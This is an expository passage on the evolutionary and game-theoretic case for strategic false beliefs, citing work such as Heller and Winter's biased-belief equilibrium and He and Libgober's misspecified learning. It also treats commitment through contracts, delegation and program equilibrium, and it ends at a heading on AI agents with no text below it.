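Here *α* is the true intercept and *b* measures how strongly one player's output lowers the other's price. Setting *α* to 12 and *b* to 1 gives 2.4. The proof covers values of *b* strictly between −1 and 1, so identical products (*b* = 1) are the limiting case. Accurate players die out unless *b* is zero, in which case neither player's output affects the other's price. Extreme optimists also die out, because they produce far too much.

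If *b* is negative, each player's effort helps the other, and selection still favours optimism because it encourages the other player to do more. Both players can then gain from the error. With *α* at 12 and *b* at −1/2, each overestimates *α* by about 1.1 and earns about 66.6, compared with 64 when both are accurate. So a distortion that spreads through a whole population doesn't always make its members poorer.

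### Mistaken beliefs and unusual tastes

Ann would also produce 6 units if she knew the demand but got enjoyment worth 3 from each unit she sold. Bob would respond in the same way, and both would earn the same profits as before. If only profits decide who multiplies, selection favours a false belief about demand and a love of selling equally. The theorem therefore supports the claim that some distortion will survive, but gives no reason to expect a false belief rather than a distorted preference.

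The two distortions differ in whether the outcome contradicts Ann's expectation. The mistaken Ann expects a price of 6 and gets 3, which ought to make her suspicious, while the Ann who loves selling expects 3 and gets it. A false belief must therefore survive contrary evidence as well as competition, and the theory of biased-belief equilibria is about which errors could last.

Much of the research concerns preferences. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example in which people fish in pairs from a shared lake. Two people who care only about their own success each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful newcomer counts half of the other person's gain as his own loss. When he fishes with one of them, he puts in 4.52, the other person cuts back to 3.87, and the newcomer earns 16.02. This small advantage is enough for spite to spread while it is rare.

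Spite that strong wouldn't take over completely, because two such people earn about 14.8 each when they meet, and someone who isn't spiteful would earn slightly more against either of them. Among preferences of this form, the stable one is that of a person who counts only a fifth of the other person's gain as a loss. By the same reasoning, selection favours mild altruism in settings where one person's effort makes the other's more productive.

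Alger also points out that nobody knows in advance which preferences are available for evolution to act on, so researchers must decide which ones to include. Most studies of preferences that others can see include only degrees of altruism and spite. A degree of spite that is stable in these studies may therefore be stable only against other degrees of altruism and spite.

### Overconfidence in fights over a resource

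Ann's false belief about demand helps her by changing what Bob does. But in a model that the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, overconfidence can spread even if it doesn't impress anybody.

In Johnson and Fowler's model, two individuals can each claim a valuable resource. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. If neither does, it goes to waste. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

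A simplified version shows where this condition comes from. Ann and Bob can each claim a prize worth *r*, and a fight has a cost of *c* for each of them. They are equally likely to be the stronger one. Each misjudges the other's strength by the same fixed amount, too high or too low with equal probability, and their errors are independent. Bob judges his own strength correctly, but Ann rates herself very slightly too high. Her overrating changes what she does only when she would otherwise have thought herself just too weak to claim.

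There are two equally likely ways for that to happen. In the first, Ann is really stronger, but she has overestimated Bob. He will claim only if he has underestimated her, which happens half the time. By claiming she therefore gets *r* half the time and *r* − *c* the other half, or *r* − *c*/2 on average. In the second, she is weaker than Bob and has underestimated him, though not by quite enough to think she could win. He is far enough ahead to claim whichever way he misjudges her, so she fights, loses and pays *c*. Her average gain from claiming is

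½(*r* − *c*/2) − ½*c* = ½(*r* − 3*c*/2)

A little overconfidence therefore helps if the prize is more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 2, Ann gains 3 in the first case and loses 2 in the second. If the prize is only 2, she gains 1 and still loses 2, so she would do better to judge herself accurately.

When the cost of fighting is very high, underconfident individuals do better instead. In the simplified version, the cost must be more than three times the value of the prize. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) note that the model can also produce a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals.

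In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated conflict between states. Overconfident states came to predominate over unbiased and underconfident ones, even though overconfidence makes wars more frequent and more costly. The simulation concerns which states survive, so it doesn't imply that overconfidence benefits the world as a whole.

### Does the overconfident player need a false belief?

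Van Veelen and Nowak point out that two kinds of player could show the winning behaviour in Johnson and Fowler's model. One is overconfident and claims the resource only when she thinks she is stronger. The other is fully rational and needs no false belief, because she would sometimes claim the resource even if her opponent seemed slightly stronger.

The simplified version confirms this. Suppose Ann judges her own strength correctly and Bob seems slightly stronger than her. She knows that she may have overestimated him and that he may back down. If the prize is more than one and a half times the cost, she should claim it anyway. Her overconfidence was useful only because it made up for a bad rule that ignored how much was at stake. The model therefore doesn't conflict with the principle about lone decision-makers, which assumes a better rule.

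Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, criticise explanations of this kind for paying too little attention to the difference between cognitive biases and outcome biases. They argue that a cognitive bias can be optimal but an outcome bias can't. Ann overestimates her own strength, but this improves her decisions about when to claim. Marshall and colleagues add that evidence of a cognitive bias is hard to collect because only the person who has it experiences it. Watching Ann claim resources wouldn't reveal whether she was overconfident or merely knew when a risk was worth taking.

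Johnson and Fowler offered a defence the same year with two other researchers in *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), which compares useful biases to a smoke alarm. Engineers make the alarm sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because a false alarm is much less serious than a missed fire. Similarly, a pedestrian who always assumes that a car is coming will waste some time but is less likely to die.

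They accept that a pedestrian with accurate beliefs could be just as careful, if she knew the probabilities and consequences and could work out what to do. But they reply that brains often lack this information and find the calculation difficult. A biased belief might be quicker and take less energy. It might also evolve more easily from abilities the brain already has. Even if a better solution exists, natural selection can't reach it if that requires a long series of harmful changes.

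This is a plausible account of how a false belief could evolve, but it depends on accurate calculation being impossible or taking too many resources. It also doesn't rule out a simpler solution, in which the belief stays accurate and only the threshold for action changes. The smoke alarm works this way, since it has no beliefs about fires, only a threshold for sounding. Johnson and colleagues cite neuroscience suggesting that human biases often affect thought as well as behaviour. But the philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that this type of explanation fits poorly with existing data on optimism and overconfidence, and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

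Bluffing is another possible substitute for a false belief. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, built a model in which overconfidence and bluffing can both evolve. Both became common. Bluffing tended to reach a higher level, but it was generally less resistant to punishment.

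## Which false beliefs are stable, and when learning preserves them

Even if competition favours error, it may not favour the same error for long. A firm owner who overestimates demand does well until a rival makes a more profitable error or she compares her forecasts with her sales. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, the economists Heller and Winter (2020) worked out which errors could survive competition from every other error.

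### Biased-belief equilibrium

Their players understand the game but can be wrong about what the other player is doing. In the first stage, each player has a *distortion function*, which turns the other's real action into the action she believes he is taking. An accurate player's function always gives the truth, while a *blind* player's function gives the same answer whatever the other does. In the second stage they play the *biased game*, in which each makes the best reply to the action she believes she is facing. If Bob really plays *y*, Ann believes he is playing *ψ*(*y*), and she chooses the *x* that maximises

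Π(*x*, *ψ*(*y*))

where Π is her true payoff function. Bob does the same with his own distortion.

The result is a *biased-belief equilibrium* if neither player would earn more with a different distortion. To check this for Ann, we replace her function with any other, let both players settle into an equilibrium of the new biased game, and compare her real earnings with what she earned before. Heller and Winter mainly imagine distortions spreading as people imitate successful mentors, but the same mathematics describes two employers who each appoint a mistaken agent to play for them.

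Accurate beliefs on both sides often fail this test. In the example of two firms whose price is 12 minus their total output, owners with accurate beliefs each produce 4 and earn 16. If Ann were convinced that Bob produced nothing, she would produce 6, Bob would cut his output to 3, and she would earn 18, as a Stackelberg leader does. But suppose both owners have blind beliefs, so that each would still believe the other produces 4 whatever the other actually did. Both beliefs are true, and neither owner can profit from a new distortion, because the other won't react to it. Heller and Winter show that blind beliefs can support any Nash equilibrium in this way. Ignoring signs of change protects the owners, much as refusing to see a demand protected players in Copenhagen.

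The theory also needs two restrictions. First, distortions must be *monotone*, meaning Ann may misjudge how far Bob has raised his price but can't think he has lowered it. Second, a player can't respond to a change she doesn't perceive. If Bob acquires a new distortion and Ann believes he is acting as before, she must go on acting as before, provided this is still an equilibrium.

Chicken shows why the rule about unperceived changes matters. Suppose each driver believes that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, whatever he really does. With the payoffs used earlier, swerving and going straight then look equally good to her. She might always swerve for a driver who shares her distortion and always go straight at one with a different distortion. Everyone would then swerve and get a payoff of 3, and a driver with a new distortion would do no better. But she thinks the two kinds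 of driver behave identically, so she has no reason to treat them differently.

Beliefs that aren't monotone can support cooperation for equally strange reasons. Heller and Winter add a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, withdrawing, which leaves both players with nothing. Each player mistakes a cooperator for someone who is about to withdraw. Nothing she does matters against someone who withdraws, so she may as well cooperate, and both do well. If the other player defects even occasionally, she notices and defects too. The weakness of the example is that her belief isn't monotone, since the more he cooperates, the more she thinks he is withdrawing.

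If either restriction is dropped, then in large classes of games some pair of distortions supports nearly any outcome that meets two conditions. Each player's action must be a best reply to some strategy her opponent could play, and each player must earn more than a hostile but sensible opponent could limit her to.

### Wishful thinking and pessimism

Under both restrictions, the direction of a stable error depends on how the players respond to each other. Heller and Winter define *wishful thinking* as a player's belief that the other is acting in a way that would be better for her than his actual behavior.

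Suppose Ann and Bob own shops at opposite ends of a street, with 100 customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one item, choosing a shop based on its price and how far away it is. To a customer, walking the whole street is as bad as paying 1 more. The best price for either owner is halfway between the other's price and 1. If both owners have accurate beliefs, they charge 1 and earn 50 each.

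Now suppose each thinks the other's price is twice what it is, minus 1. When Bob charges 2, Ann thinks he charges 3, so she charges 2 as well. He makes the same mistake about her, and both earn 100. If Bob corrected his mistake, he would undercut her at 1.50. She would think he was charging 2 and cut her own price to 1.50. He would undercut her again, and they would end up back at 1, earning 50 each instead of 100.

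In this game a high price from one owner encourages a high price from the other. When firms choose quantities instead, the more one produces, the less the other wants to produce. Wishful thinking is stable there too, but it means believing that the other firm produces less than it does. Like overestimating demand, this error helps an owner who makes it alone but hurts both owners if they both make it. If each underestimates the other's output by 1.5, they each produce 4.5 and earn 13.5 instead of 16.

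Pessimism about the other player's effort is stable in games where each player gains from the other's effort but the two respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose Ann tries harder when Bob does, but Bob slacks off when Ann tries harder. If Ann underestimates Bob's effort, she does less, and she benefits because Bob does more to make up for it. If Bob underestimates Ann's effort, he does more, and he benefits because Ann then does more too.

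In some games, these errors have little effect. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever a player believes about the other, so the errors don't change the result. In a zero-sum game, they can change what the players do but not their equilibrium payoffs.

Heller and Winter think the mixed class is less common, so they predict more wishful thinking than pessimism. They cite experiments in which people do think wishfully, though how much varies with the setting. This is weak support, because people might believe what they want to be true even if it gave them no strategic advantage. In a better test, which they also propose, players would predict the behaviour of their own opponent and of someone in the same role playing against somebody else. If the error is strategic, players should be less accurate about their own opponent.

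### A stubborn believer in Chicken

Every game also has a biased-belief equilibrium in which one player is blind and the other is accurate. The blind player earns what a Stackelberg leader would earn if the leader could commit only to actions that are a best reply to something the other player might do.

In Chicken, suppose Ann is convinced that Bob will swerve, whatever he really does, and Bob sees everything accurately. Ann goes straight and gets 4, while Bob swerves and gets 1. No other belief could give Ann more than 4. Bob can't gain by becoming stubborn too, because Ann would still go straight, and he would get 0 from a crash instead of 1. There is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed, and the theory doesn't predict which of them will be stubborn.

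Ann's belief that Bob will swerve is true. It is distorted only in that she would still hold it if he went straight. He never does, so experience gives her no reason to change her mind. The equivalent belief in the quantity game, that Bob produces nothing, is easier to refute because the price shows that he produces something.

Chicken also has biased-belief equilibria in which both drivers are wrong. For example, each swerves only 40% of the time but believes that the other swerves half the time, so she is indifferent between swerving and going straight. If either became more willing to swerve, the other would notice and go straight. They crash 36% of the time, compared with 25% when both randomise with accurate beliefs, and each gets an average payoff of 1.68 instead of 2.

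### Why experience may not correct the error

An owner who expects a price of 6 and gets 3 month after month ought to notice. Heller and Winter don't model how people form their beliefs, so they have no detailed reply to this objection. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) does model how beliefs form. Its agents learn from data by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, but some of them start with a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. However much data such an agent collects, she ends up with whichever of her false hypotheses fits best. Selection then favors models whose holders actually earn more.

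Their main illustration is a duopoly like Ann and Bob's. The price is again 12 minus total output, now with some random variation, and Bob's beliefs about it are accurate. Ann is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when the true effect is 1. She estimates the intercept, the 12 in the formula, from the prices she sees.

Suppose both start by producing 4, so that the price averages 4. Ann reasons that 8 units must have lowered the price by 4, which puts the intercept at 8. Under that belief, her best reply to Bob's 4 units is 6, so she produces 6. Bob cuts back to 3 and the price falls to 3. Ann revises her estimate of the intercept to 7.5, and her best output is still 6. She now earns 18, as a Stackelberg leader would, and the average price is exactly what she expects because her two errors cancel out at the only level of output she observes.

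The next table shows where Ann ends up if she holds other fixed beliefs about the slope, the amount by which one extra unit lowers the price. In every row, the average price matches her expectation.

| Slope Ann believes in | Her output | Intercept she infers | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 15.75 | 13.5 |
| 1 (the truth) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 17.28 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 18 |
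| 0.25 | 8 | 4.5 | 16 |

Ann can be sure of gaining from a false belief only if her model excludes the true slope. If it included the true slope along with some false ones, there would be an equilibrium in which she learned the truth and earned 16 like everyone else.

Whether a false belief helps an agent can also depend on what else the agent has to learn. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober 2020), an earlier version of the paper, studies firms with private information about demand, some of which overestimate how closely their rivals' information resembles their own. Against accurate rivals, these firms earn more than accurate firms do if they have to infer from prices how strongly output affects the price, but less if they already know this.

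Pricing software can make similar mistakes without anyone intending it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses firms that estimate demand from their own price and ignore their rivals' prices. If Ann's and Bob's prices tend to rise together, Ann loses few customers when she raises hers, because Bob has raised his too. She therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to her price, and charges more than the price that would maximise her profit given Bob's. The error disappears if their prices are uncorrelated. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) traces a similar mistake to analysts who run price experiments without ensuring that the timing is random.

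Some errors of this kind don't last. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), firms estimate how their rivals react to price changes. When prices happen to move together for a while, each firm concludes that its rivals will follow a price rise. Prices then climb to the level a monopolist would choose. Once they stop climbing, the apparent connection between the firms' prices weakens, and prices eventually fall back to the Nash level.

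### The illusion of control

No false model does better against accurate opponents than one that resembles what psychologists call the *illusion of control*. Ann believes that results depend only on her own action, and for each action she expects the result that Bob's best reply would produce. In the duopoly, she believes that the price is 6 minus half her own output. She therefore produces 6, Bob replies with 3, and the price is 3, as she expected.

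For a single game, one fixed belief of this kind is enough. Learning matters when the game varies and nobody tells Ann which one she is playing. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, X and Y. Each has three actions, and the payoffs are chances of winning a prize. The best commitment is action 2 in X, which wins 30% of the time, and action 1 in Y, which wins 50% of the time. Accurate players already win 30% in X but only 40% in Y.

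Suppose Ann has two hypotheses, both of which leave Bob out. The first, which suits X, gives actions 1, 2 and 3 winning probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The second, which suits Y, gives them 0.5, 0.14 and 0.4. If she is in Y but starts with the first hypothesis, she plays action 2 and expects to win 30% of the time, but wins only 14%. The second hypothesis predicts 14%, so she adopts it, switches to action 1 and wins half the time. If she is in X but starts with the second hypothesis, she plays action 1, wins 10% of the time instead of the expected 50%, and switches to action 2. Her data always lead her to the best commitment, even though both hypotheses are false.

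Someone with a single fixed belief follows the same rule in both games. That rule must include an answer to action 3, and for each possible answer there is an equilibrium in which she does worse than accurate players:

| Player | Game X | Game Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 1 | 0.1 | at most 0.55 | at most 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 2 | at most 0.3 | 0.14 | at most 0.22 |
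| Fixed belief, answers 3 with 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Illusion of control, with learning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

He and Libgober turn this into a theorem. In it, newcomers can *invade* if, while rare, they earn more than the majority in every equilibrium. When there are finitely many games and actions, some learning model can invade an accurate population if accurate players earn less than a Stackelberg leader in at least one game, and if players can tell from the results which game it is. Each fixed rule has a list of payoffs, one for each game. If no single weighted average of these lists matches the accurate players' payoffs in every game, then there is some mixture of the games in which no fixed belief can invade.

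This condition requires the best commitment to differ substantially between games. If the true slope in the duopoly is 1 in half of the games and 1.001 in the other half, an owner who always believes it is 0.5 still beats accurate rivals. If nobody's payoff depends on what others do, no false model can invade an accurate population.

### Errors that are weak when rare and strong when common

An error can also fail when few people hold it and succeed once most people do, which He and Libgober call *stability reversal*. In their example, two partners each invest 1 or 2. Each partner's payoff is his own investment times the project's productivity, less an extra cost if he invests 2. True productivity equals total investment, apart from random variation. With an extra cost of 5.5, which satisfies their conditions, the payoffs are:

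| | Bob invests 1 | Bob invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 |
| Ann invests 2 | 0.5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so players with accurate beliefs always invest 1. Misjudging one's partner makes no difference here, but misjudging the returns does. Suppose some people wrongly believe that productivity is *b* times total investment, minus 6, and estimate *b* from experience. Because they wrongly subtract 6, they have to overestimate *b* to explain the results they see.

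While these people are rare, nearly all their partners are accurate and invest 1. They invest 2, see a productivity of 3 and conclude that *b* is 3. They therefore expect to earn 0.5 from investing 2 and nothing from investing 1, so they keep investing 2. They earn 0.5, while accurate players earn 2 with each other. Accurate players also do better against a mistaken partner, earning 3 compared with 2.5 for a mistaken player.

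Once mistaken people are common, they mostly meet each other. Both partners invest 2, productivity is 4, and they conclude that *b* is 2.5. With this lower estimate, investing 2 still looks best with a partner who invests 2, but no longer with one who invests 1. They therefore earn 2.5 with each other and invest only 1 with accurate partners, who get 2. A trial that put a few mistaken people into an accurate population would suggest that the error can't survive, even though it would persist once most people shared it. He and Libgober prove that this can't happen between two fixed beliefs, because it requires the same model to lead people to different conclusions depending on whom they mostly meet.

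### How the other side knows

He and Libgober don't explain where errors come from, and they accept that some may be too obvious to arise. They assume that people settle into new beliefs and habits much faster than the groups grow or shrink, and that nobody abandons a model after watching how others behave.

A more important assumption is that players know what kind of opponent they are facing. Bob swerves for a stubborn Ann because he has learned how drivers like her behave. Heller and Winter assume that people can recognise an opponent with an unusual distortion, although they needn't know what the distortion is. All their results hold if people recognise such opponents with a probability close enough to 1, but only some hold if the probability is low. They suggest that certain habits, such as reading a partisan newspaper or passionately following an ideology, both preserve a belief and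 show it to others.

In He and Libgober's hedge fund example, a fund promotes its theory of the market to clients, so its rivals know the theory too, and its staff won't readily give up methods they have spent years learning. If opponents could never tell mistaken players from accurate ones, the advantage of a false belief could vanish. He and Libgober show that in that case, accurate players never earn less than mistaken ones, provided there is only one game and people correctly predict how others act. Both kinds of player face the same mixture of opponents, and the accurate players make the best reply to it.

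## The view that commitment does the work and false belief is unnecessary

When the two firms compete, or the two drivers meet, Ann's false belief helps her because it fixes what she will do and Bob knows this. On the commitment view, nothing else about the belief matters. If Ann can bind herself in some other way, she can get the same benefit and keep accurate beliefs for her other decisions. Researchers who argue that selection favours distortion mostly agree that it works through commitment. Heifetz and colleagues trace their argument to Schelling and to later work on delegation, and Heller and Winter describe distorted beliefs as a form of commitment device. The overconfident fighters in Johnson and Fowler's model are an exception, because their error can help them even if nobody knows about it, but a better decision rule could replace that error too.

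### An instruction instead of an error

In the example of the two firms, where the price is 12 minus total output, Ann earned 18 instead of 16 by overestimating demand. Suppose instead that she knows the true demand and hires a manager under a contract that Bob can read and she can't change. The contract requires the manager to sell exactly 6, the quantity her error led her to produce. Bob's best reply is still 3, so she still earns 18, less the manager's cost, without anyone holding a false belief.

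She could also let the manager choose the quantity but change how she pays him. Suppose she gives him a small share of the profit, calculated as if each unit had brought in an extra 3. If he sells *x* and Bob sells *y*, he will want to maximise

(12 − *x* − *y*)*x* + 3*x* = (15 − *x* − *y*)*x*

This is what Ann was maximising when she overestimated demand, so the manager will respond to Bob as she did. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners whose firms compete on quantity choose contracts of this kind, paying managers more for extra production than it adds to profit. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners do the opposite, because they want their managers to keep prices high.

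### What a false belief costs

A contract can cover a single market, but a false belief can affect Ann's decisions in every market where she sells. Suppose she also sells in another town, where she has no competitor and the price is again 12 minus output. Her best output there is 6, which earns her 36. If she believes that the intercept is 15 in both towns, she produces 7.5 in the second and earns 33.75. Her error earns her 2 more against Bob but 2.25 less in the second town, so she would be better off knowing the truth.

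A smaller error would do less damage. If she has *n* towns to herself and makes an error of *τ* in all of them, she gains 4*τ*/3 − 2*τ*²/9 − *nτ*²/4 compared with an accurate owner. A contract that binds her only against Bob gains her 2, before subtracting its cost, no matter how many other towns she sells in.

| Towns Ann has to herself | Most profitable error | Gain from that error | A contract is better if it costs less than |
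|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.84 |

Heifetz and colleagues' theorem implies that some error always helps a bargainer a little. But if she bases many other decisions on the same belief, she should be willing to pay nearly all of that gain for a contract instead.

Real managers seem to carry overconfidence into other decisions. *Managerial Biases and Debt Contract Design* examines loans whose interest rate depends on how well the borrower performs. Overconfident managers were more likely to choose loans whose rate could rise, and their firms seem to have benefited less from such loans than firms with rational managers did. The study doesn't measure whether overconfidence helped those firms against their rivals.

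It is also harder to end a belief than a contract. Ann can give the manager's bonus an expiry date, or cancel it if Bob goes out of business. But if she is mistaken about demand, she will produce 7.5 after Bob leaves, when 6 would be best. She won't arrange to be corrected, because she doesn't know she is wrong. An owner can dismiss a mistaken manager, but this may be expensive. In the model of *Do Firms Gain From Managerial Overconfidence* (2024), moderate overconfidence lowers a manager's severance pay, while extreme overconfidence raises it and may cancel out what the firm saves on his incentive pay.

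Finally, other people can profit from Ann's error. She expects a price of 6 in the market she shares with Bob, but the real price is 3. A trader could offer to pay her the market price in exchange for a fixed 5. She would expect to make 1 on each bet but would lose 2, so ten bets would cost her 20, more than her profit of 18. An owner who misjudges the slope, as in He and Libgober's example, would correctly expect a price of 3 and refuse. But she could still lose a bet on the price at another level of output.

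### How each device binds

A contract works by making it expensive to change course. Once Bob has settled on 3, Ann would earn 20.25 by selling 4.5 but only 18 by selling 6, so any penalty above 2.25 is enough to hold her to 6. The manager with the bonus needs no penalty, since he wants to sell 6 anyway, but Ann must be unable to overrule him.

An owner can also hire someone who is already mistaken. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997), investment funds can gain by employing overconfident traders, whose overconfidence commits them to trade aggressively. *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) finds that firms competing to innovate can commit to an investment strategy by hiring overoptimistic managers, and that a manager's optimism can substitute for a special contract. But a biased manager isn't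 always equivalent to the contract an owner would have written. *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment* (Englmaier and Reisinger, 2014) finds that owners hire aggressive managers even when firms compete on price, where Fershtman and Judd's owners would have used contracts to make managers less aggressive.

In all these cases the owner has accurate beliefs and only the employee is mistaken. At least the most permissive version of Heller and Winter's theory of biased beliefs also applies to this arrangement.

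A reputation can commit a player to standing firm because giving in would reduce her later payoffs. Suppose Ann plays Chicken against a series of strangers who know her record, and survives any crashes. As long as she has never swerved, they swerve and she gets 4 each time. If she ever swerves, later opponents will treat her like anyone else, and she will average 2. When a driver refuses to give way, crashing gives her 0 instead of 1, but it preserves an extra 2 in every later game. If there is always a probability *d* of another game, she can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) more of them, so she should crash if 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, or equivalently if *d* is greater than one third. She doesn't need any false beliefs to do this, but later opponents must find out what she did.

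### Programs that read each other

More usefully, published source code lets each player's commitment depend on the other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

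Ann and Bob would both like to restrict their output to 3 each, which would raise the price to 6 and earn them 18 each. Without a commitment this fails, because if Bob produces 3, Ann can earn 20 by producing 4. Now suppose each of them submits this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    produce 3
otherwise:
    produce 4
```

Both programs produce 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program produces 4, and he can earn at most 16. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the agreement holds, at their customers' expense. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that a paper applied the same trick to the prisoner's dilemma as early as 1984.

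Heller and Winter show that no biased-belief equilibrium in this quantity game gives the firms a higher joint profit than the 32 they earn with accurate beliefs, whereas the programs give them 36. If Ann produces more, a Bob with distorted beliefs may misjudge the increase, but he will respond by producing the same amount or less, so she has no reason to hold back. A program, however, can punish her by producing more.

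Program equilibrium doesn't determine how the players share the gain, though. As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains, it can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure alone. Many of these outcomes are lopsided, so Ann and Bob may still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

The program above is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the test for identical code fails and they don't cooperate. One solution is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study a program of this kind called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof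 of cooperation". It searches for proofs up to a fixed length. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it.

Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, but their cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If this statement has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

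A program can also run the other program to see what it does. Two programs that did this to each other would never finish, so each one cooperates without checking in a small fraction of cases, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this can fail with three players, because the number of simulations can keep growing if each program simulates both of the others.

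### Secret contracts and broken ones

These devices work less well when Bob can't see them. Suppose he trusts that Ann has told her manager to produce 6, and so produces 3. Her best move is then to tell the manager secretly to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. Bob can work this out, so he doesn't trust her, and they go back to producing 4 each. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts generally leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. This result assumes everybody knows that employers and agents have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they do, an employer may include terms for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, that also commit the agent against outsiders.

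A change in American disclosure rules provides some evidence that visibility matters. In 2006 and 2007, public companies had to start disclosing how they paid their executives. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, studied industries in which a firm tends to hold back when its rivals are more aggressive, as Bob does. Before the change, about 15% of firms in these industries tied the chief executive's pay to revenue, which encourages overproduction because it partly shields the executive from production costs. In the first year of disclosure, roughly another 10% adopted the practice. The adoption rate was more than 15% among firms with above-median market shares and less than 7% among the rest.

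Rivals also seem to have responded. After disclosure, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' reliance on revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's production costs. Bloomfield found no such relationship when contracts were undisclosed. Industries are difficult to classify by how their firms compete, and other changes might explain part of the pattern. But firms did not similarly change pay based on earnings or cash flow, which makes a general change in pay policy a less likely explanation.

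An outsider may also learn something from a player's decision to hire a delegate, even if the outsider can't read the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer can make a low offer or a high one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 5 and the responder gets 1. Accepting the high offer reverses these amounts, and refusing either offer leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays for himself will accept 1, so he gets the low offer. Suppose he can instead hire a delegate at a total cost of 1. A tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract rewards him for accepting either. If the proposer can read a tough contract, he makes the high offer, and the responder keeps 4 after paying for the delegate.

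If the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract, he will make the high offer only if he is at least 80% sure that the contract is tough. In some equilibria, the proposer would be less sure than that, so the responder doesn't hire anyone. Koçkesen and Ok consider such doubts unreasonable. With a weak contract, the responder would get 1 and spend it all on the delegate, so he would have done better to play for himself. Hiring a delegate therefore suggests that the contract is tough.

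Real people may not reason this way. In an ultimatum experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that responders who delegated unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegates would be more willing to accept harsh offers. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) argue in *Unobserved Delegation* that, in theory, hidden delegation can still benefit the person who delegates, depending on whether the delegate receives instructions or incentives, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

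Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract. Once the proposer has made a low offer, the responder and his delegate together receive 1 from the proposer if they accept and nothing if they refuse. Both would gain by cancelling the tough contract and sharing the 1. A proposer who foresees this will make the low offer despite the contract.

### When a false belief is the better bond

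A false belief, like a contract, helps Ann only if Bob knows about it, so secrecy gives false beliefs no advantage over contracts. If Ann can only sign secret contracts, she can still produce 4 and earn 16, but she earned only 13.75 when she was wrong about demand and Bob didn't know it.

Renegotiation is a better argument for false beliefs. A delegate with a tough contract knows that refusing the low offer wastes money, so he will listen to a proposal to accept it. A delegate who sincerely expects a better offer has no reason to accept the low one and no contract to renegotiate. Bob could still try to change his mind with evidence, so the false belief helps only if it is harder to change than the contract. A false belief may also be the only available option where courts won't enforce a commitment, as with a threat to ram another car.

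False beliefs may also require less understanding than contracts. Somebody must understand the game well enough to write a contract that specifies what the manager should do, but selection can spread a useful error, such as the illusion of control, without anybody understanding why it works. The commitment view therefore shows that an agent with good commitment devices doesn't need a false belief, but it doesn't show that competition will produce those devices before it produces the false belief.

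### Whether AI agents have better devices

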